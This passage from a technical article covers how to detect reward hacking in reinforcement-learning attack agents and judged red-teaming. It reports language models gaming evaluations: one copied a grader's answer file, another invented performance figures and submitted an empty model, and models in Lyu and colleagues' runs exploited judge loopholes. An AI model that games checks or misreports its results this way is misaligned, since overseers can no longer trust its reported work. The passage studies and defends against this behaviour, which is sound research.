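The drop from 207 to 72 reflects the caution the designers asked for, since every route to the target includes at least one high-risk machine and the more cautious attackers controlled only one. Under a reward for services alone, the same drop would look like a failure. The paper's discussion places one of the riskier routes at a scale of 3 instead of 1, so the exact point where the attackers became more careful is uncertain.

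The method also partly accounts for the smaller number of services. Before training, the simulator adds other machines to the attacker's goal if scanning them would earn a positive reward, and fewer machines qualify as the penalties for scanning rise. At a scale of 11, even the scan with the smallest penalty loses 11 points, so it has to reveal at least 12 services to earn a positive reward. The result therefore doesn't reliably show how much caution the attackers learned.

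A second objective can still have the wrong weight. Huang and colleagues describe their scale factors as experimental, and their results don't show whether a particular defender would consider 135 fewer services a sensible trade for controlling one less risky machine. Normann and colleagues' bonus for using fewer rounds may have reduced their agents' success on new machines, though speed is a reasonable thing to want from an attacker.

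## How to tell whether a bonus has changed what the agent pursues

A badly chosen bonus does little harm if the designer notices the problem during training and removes it. It is much more dangerous if the training curve keeps rising while the agent stops pursuing its goal. The risk of using bonuses therefore depends partly on whether a test would reveal this change and how early it would do so.

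### A score that doesn't depend on the reward

The simplest test is to measure success separately from the reward. Take the earlier example of circling between hosts, with a bonus of 1 per move and γ = 0.95. Suppose the agent at first goes to the goal in every episode, then circles in half of them, and finally circles in all of them.

| Episodes spent circling | Success rate | Return from success | Return from bonuses | Total return |
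|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.57 | 2.85 | 11.43 |
| Half | 50% | 4.29 | 11.43 | 15.71 |
| All | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The return rises from 11.43 to 15.71 to 20 while success falls from 100% to 50% to 0%, so a designer who plots only the return sees steady improvement.

The success rate has to come from a source outside the reward calculation, such as the simulator's record of whether the data left the network. Bates and colleagues used a score of this kind for their defenders, the count of compromised nodes, and found that it correlated poorly with the average reward per episode. They point out that the count relies on information only a simulator has, so it can't be used to monitor an agent on a real network.

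A low success rate can mean that the agent prefers the bonus or that it never learned to reach the goal. A high success rate may include runs in which the agent succeeded by a route the designer would reject. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) therefore scores each run for both correctness and shortcuts, though it tests general-purpose language models on data and programming tasks, not attackers. A program outside the model's sandbox recomputes the correct output, and a separate set of rules searches the log for shortcuts. In one run, a model found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them, so the run counted as both correct and exploitative. In another, a model invented performance figures and submitted an empty file in place of a trained model. This submission passed every check the model could see but failed the hidden recomputation.

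Log rules catch only the shortcuts their author anticipated. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. None of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit, but with a sample that small, the true share of unflagged runs with exploits could still be almost 6%, a wide margin given measured exploit rates of 0% to 13.9%.

### Finding the term responsible

Logging each reward term separately adds almost no overhead and can reveal a change during training. In the circling example, bonuses grow from 25% of the return to 73% and then 100%. For potential-based shaping, the log can also be used to check the code, because the shaping term's discounted total should equal −Φ(s₀) in every finished episode. In the earlier case where the designer forgot to set the potential to zero after a capture, that total would be 10.29 instead of 0.

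A reward term can distort the agent's behavior even when it adds little to the logged reward. The CyberBattleSim attacker that lost a point for each impossible move avoided the penalty by never connecting to another machine. Its logged penalties would have been close to zero, so a designer looking for large terms would have overlooked them.

With separate logs, the designer can also calculate the bonus at which two observed behaviours swap places. Suppose the behaviours have returns G₁ and G₂ without the bonus, and their discounted numbers of bonuses are N₁ and N₂. They score equally when the bonus is

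$$b^* = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{N_2 - N_1}$$

Going to the goal returns 8.57 and collects 2.85 bonuses, while circling returns 0 and collects 20, so b* is 0.5, the same threshold as before. This calculation requires no further training, but it covers only behaviours already in the log, so the designer can't calculate b* if the agent hasn't discovered circling yet.

Rescoring saved episodes works in a similar way. The designer removes the bonuses from the recorded rewards, recalculates each return and checks whether the episodes that scored best in training still score best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn this comparison into a single number. They calculate the correlation ρ between the episodes' returns under two rewards and convert it to a distance:

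$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the returns rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. For a mixture of direct and circling episodes, the distance is 0 when a bonus of 0.3 is removed and 1 when a bonus of 1 is removed.

Rescoring can't show what the agent would have learned without the bonus. It can also wrongly suggest that potential-based shaping has changed what the agent pursues when episodes start in different states, because −Φ(s₀) then varies between episodes. In one simple task, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that always have the same best policies. Comparing only episodes with the same starting state avoids this error, provided the final potential is also the same.

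To find out what a reward term does to learning, the designer has to remove it and train new agents, which researchers call an ablation. Bates and colleagues used two dense rewards in Yawning Titan that differ only in their penalties for actions, so comparing them serves as an ablation of those penalties. For agents trained with PPO, removing the penalties barely changed the average number of compromised nodes. For DQN agents, it reduced the average by about 30%. All of that improvement came from episodes where the defender moved first, where the average fell from 6.81 to 0.77. A term that looks harmless with one learning algorithm may therefore do harm with another.

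Removing terms one at a time can also miss a problem that either of two terms is enough to cause. Suppose each move in the circling example earns 0.6 for changing hosts and 0.6 for changing the state. Removing either bonus leaves 0.6, which is still above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent keeps circling and neither bonus seems to matter. The effect appears only when the designer removes both. Ablations also require many training runs. Testing a reward with ten removable terms takes 11 versions, or 110 training runs at ten runs per version.

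Varying a term's weight gives more information than removing it. The designer might train agents with bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 and plot the success rate against the bonus. If success collapses between 0.3 and 0.7, a bonus of 0.1 is well below the threshold, but 0.3 may be too close to it. Returns can't be used for this comparison, because the same behaviour scores more as the bonus grows. If agents circle even at 0.3, where going to the goal scores best, the cause is training rather than how the reward ranks policies. The result holds only for the tested settings, since the threshold depends on γ.

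### Counting actions and changing the network

Counting what the agent does can reveal a change in behaviour before anyone knows which reward term caused it. Useful counts for an attacker include returns to earlier states, actions taken after the goal comes within reach, and episodes that end early, with the reason each one ended. In the circling example, the final action becomes available after three moves. An agent heading for the goal takes it immediately, one that first visits ten extra hosts takes it ten steps late, and one that circles never takes it. A growing number of early detections could mean that step penalties have made capture attractive.

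These counts need a baseline, because repetition can be sensible. An attacker may have to retry a step that fails at random, or wait for a defender to move on. The designer can compare the agent with one trained without the bonus, or with a known successful attack.

Even a clear difference from the baseline may be harmless. Bates and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without action penalties. When the defender moved first, the agents trained with penalties restored nodes on 41 of 100 steps, compared with 60 for those trained without them. They placed more decoys instead, which had a smaller penalty. The penalties evidently changed the agents' tactics, although the overall averages were almost the same.

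Good behaviour on the training network can also hide a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach A, B or C. The user prefers them in that order, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. For an attack agent, A might be the server with the target data, B a backup copy, and C a decoy that earns several bonuses.

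Testing the agent on held-out networks, which it never saw in training, can expose such errors if earning the bonus there doesn't go along with reaching the goal. Some of these networks could have longer routes, more irrelevant hosts, a defender, or a path that avoids the subnet with the bonus. If new networks come from the same random generator, the bonus and the goal may still coincide as they did in training. A drop in success doesn't prove that the bonus caused it, because agents often do worse on unfamiliar networks. The designer needs to test agents trained without the bonus on the same networks and compare the two drops.

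Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a late decline, like the one in the privilege-escalation agents trained with a bonus for using fewer rounds. It also exaggerates success. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and the designer tests each one 100 times, the best will score about 86% on average. Reporting the last checkpoint beside the best one shows whether performance declined after that point, and retesting the best one on new episodes removes the exaggeration. Neither check shows whether the bonus caused a decline, since training can become unstable without one.

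### Bad episodes and bad training runs

An average can hide rare but serious failures. Tail risk measures these as the mean score in the worst 5% of episodes. Designers should also report the spread across training runs, because two agents trained with the same reward can turn out very differently. A common measure of spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results.

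In a made-up example, a designer trains five agents with the same reward and tests each in eight episodes, scoring the percentage of the target data it copies.

| Training run | Scores in eight episodes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 in all eight | 90 |
| 2 | 100 in seven, 20 in one | 90 |
| 3 | 80 in all eight | 80 |
| 4 | 100 in six, 50 in one, 30 in one | 85 |
| 5 | 40 in seven, 0 in one | 35 |

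The overall average is 76. The worst 5% of the 40 episodes are the two that scored 0 and 20, so the tail risk is their average, 10. The run averages, in order, are 35, 80, 85, 90 and 90. The middle half spans 80 to 90, so the interquartile range is 10.

The interquartile range would still be 10 if run 5 had averaged 75, so it doesn't reflect that run's failure. With only a few runs, it is better to publish every average. Pooling the episodes also mixes a good agent's rare lapse, the score of 20, with a poor agent's score of 0. Calculating tail risk for each agent separates these two problems but takes many more test episodes. Bates and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes, which puts 50 in the worst 5%.

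Tail risk is uninformative if the score records only success or failure. Once an agent fails in at least 5% of episodes, the worst 5% are all failures, so the tail risk is 0 whether the agent fails in 6% of episodes or 60%. A graded score, such as the number of times a defender detects the attacker, avoids this problem.

The normalised spread that Bates and colleagues report is harder to interpret. They subtract the mean from each run's average training reward and divide by σ before taking the interquartile range. If σ is the standard deviation across runs, as the symbol suggests, dividing by it removes the spread they want to measure. Averages of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 would have the same normalised spread as averages of 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72. With an independent score and no normalisation, the interquartile range would be 20 for the first set and 2 for the second.

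### Comparing rewards before training

A designer can also compare two reward functions before training any agents. The best-known method is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues developed to ignore potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

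The designer draws S and S′ independently from a chosen distribution of states, and A from a distribution of actions. If the reward includes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first term in the expectation subtracts γΦ(s′) and the second adds Φ(s) back. The potentials of the randomly drawn states cancel on average, so C(R) is the same with or without the shaping.

EPIC then compares the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, using the same distance formula as for episode returns. Rewards that differ only in scale and potential-based shaping have a distance of 0. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that share a best route when every move works but have different best routes when the agent sometimes slips. EPIC therefore detected a difference that tests without slips could have missed.

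However, a small distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The table compares the circling example's success reward with and without a bonus for each move. The comparison assumes that the agent can only move between neighbouring hosts or take the final action from the last one. The calculation weights the four hosts and the ended state equally, and does the same for the eight possible transitions, including staying in the ended state.

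| Bonus per move | EPIC distance from the success-only reward | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | Going to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | Both score the same |
| 1 | 0.07 | Circling |

The distance grows smoothly and stays small, although the best behaviour changes completely at 0.5. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

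$$\text{loss} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ‖R‖₂ is the size of the correct reward, and K is larger when the coverage distribution gives too little weight to transitions that the best policies use. With a bonus of 1, the limit is above 600. The agent can't lose more than 8.57 in this example, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible loss.

The result also depends on which states and transitions the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a maze reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way location, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 when the transitions came from random actions, 0.00005 when they came from an expert and 0.397 when they came from a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared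 with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Yet with random actions, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than a learned reward that produced good agents. A designer could miss a bonus in the same way if it is in a part of the network that neither random attackers nor experts visit.

Sampling enough transitions is hard in a large environment. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of starting state, action and next state. An agent that moves only to neighbouring squares can experience fewer than 400 of them, and EPIC becomes unreliable when most of the reward values it needs are missing. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that when a reward is learned from data, EPIC may also use its values for transitions outside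 the training data, where they can be inaccurate. A designer who wrote the reward by hand can at least calculate it for any transition.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC limits the worst-case loss neither from above nor from below, if one defines that loss as they do. They propose distances that take into account how the environment responds to actions. Such a distance would identify the problem in the circling example exactly. If the agent makes T moves before the final action, its bonuses add up to 20b(1 − γᵀ) and success adds 10γᵀ. Writing G for the return without bonuses, the total is

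$$20b + (1-2b)\,G$$

The ranking of policies stays the same when b is below 0.5 and reverses completely when b is above 0.5. A STARC distance is therefore 0 below the threshold and treats the two rewards as opposites above it.

That precision comes from tying the result to one environment, so the designer would have to repeat the comparison for each network. EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it can compare rewards for networks that don't exist yet. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that the best-performing STARC distances need estimates of future returns, which can take as much computation as training an agent. In practice, neither kind of distance can replace an independent measure of success.

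### Checking the wins that a judge awards

When a model judges success, there is no independent score, so the designer has to check the model's judgments. Some apparent successes have nothing to do with the attack. Liu and colleagues warn that the guardrail may have been offline, or a broken filter may have let everything through.

Their scoring gives the attacker zero reward if the target's response is empty or the program can't read the judge's output, so an invalid measurement can't count as a win. They also leave these attempts out of training, because even a zero can distort group-relative training. Suppose two valid attempts in a group of four earn 0.4 each and two invalid ones count as 0. The average is 0.2, so training would reinforce both valid attempts, although neither did better than the other.

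Failing closed can also discard a real weakness, such as an input that crashes the target. Liu and colleagues count invalid attempts separately, so the designer can investigate if these attempts become more common.

If an attack must contain a particular piece of data, a separate check can confirm that it does. How far to trust a pass depends on the check's error rates and on how often the attacker's attempts contain the data. The best check in Liu and colleagues' comparison missed the data in 3% of the attacker-written cases that contained it and wrongly accepted 2.5% of those that didn't. With those rates, if 90% of an attacker's attempts contain the data, only about 0.3% of the attempts that pass are invalid. If 10% contain it, about 19% of those that pass are invalid. Because an attacker's habits change during training, the designer has to review samples throughout. A pass establishes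 only that the attack was valid, not that it succeeded.

A set of known false wins, like the 274 that Liu and colleagues confirmed, tests whether a new judge repeats the old one's mistakes. A judge that rejected every attack would pass this test, so the designer also needs a reviewed set of real wins. To estimate how common false wins are, people have to review a random sample of the wins the judge reports. If they find ten false wins among 200, the true rate probably lies between 3% and 9%. Comparing samples from early and late in training would show whether false wins are becoming more common. An increase would suggest that the attacker is learning to exploit the judge, although the share could also rise because real wins have become harder to find.

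### Predicting which judge errors training will exploit

A designer may be able to predict some of this exploitation before training. Lyu and colleagues based their predictions on exposure, the expected number of worthless answers per training step that follow a given pattern and earn reward.

They sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model, about 5% of the number in a training run, to estimate how often it produced each of 14 such patterns. They also tested how often each judge accepted a typical example of each pattern on 471 maths problems. They planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples and rotated these rates between three starting models, so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

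In the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, exposure identified the first exploited pattern whenever exploitation occurred. The table shows how well different measures separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with the four main judges, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Accuracy of ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 0.937 |
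| How often the model produces the pattern | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The judge's error rate alone did almost as well on this measure, but it identified the first exploited pattern only half the time. Ordinary accuracy was misleading. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run.

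In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of training steps each time. This is a stricter test than the main runs because, in each run, one of the components alone would have predicted the wrong pattern.

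The method can't predict exploitation of a pattern that nobody has listed, and it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six further runs, the other planted pattern had taken over by the end, even though its initial exposure was lower than that of any pattern exploited first. A pattern's absence from 4,000 samples also doesn't prove that it won't be exploited. Such a pattern could still earn up to 0.19 rewards per step, and in the main runs, exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation took hold. At the maximum rate, a pattern would reach 234 rewards after about 1,200 steps, four times the length of these runs.

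These results come from maths problems, where a hidden checker had the right answers. For an attack agent, people would first have to sample the starting attacker's attempts, review the wins and sort the judge's mistakes into patterns. Exposure might also be a less accurate predictor for such an agent.

Closing the first loophole may not help for long. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern, and the model exploited a different one each time. In two of those runs, they blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 training steps.
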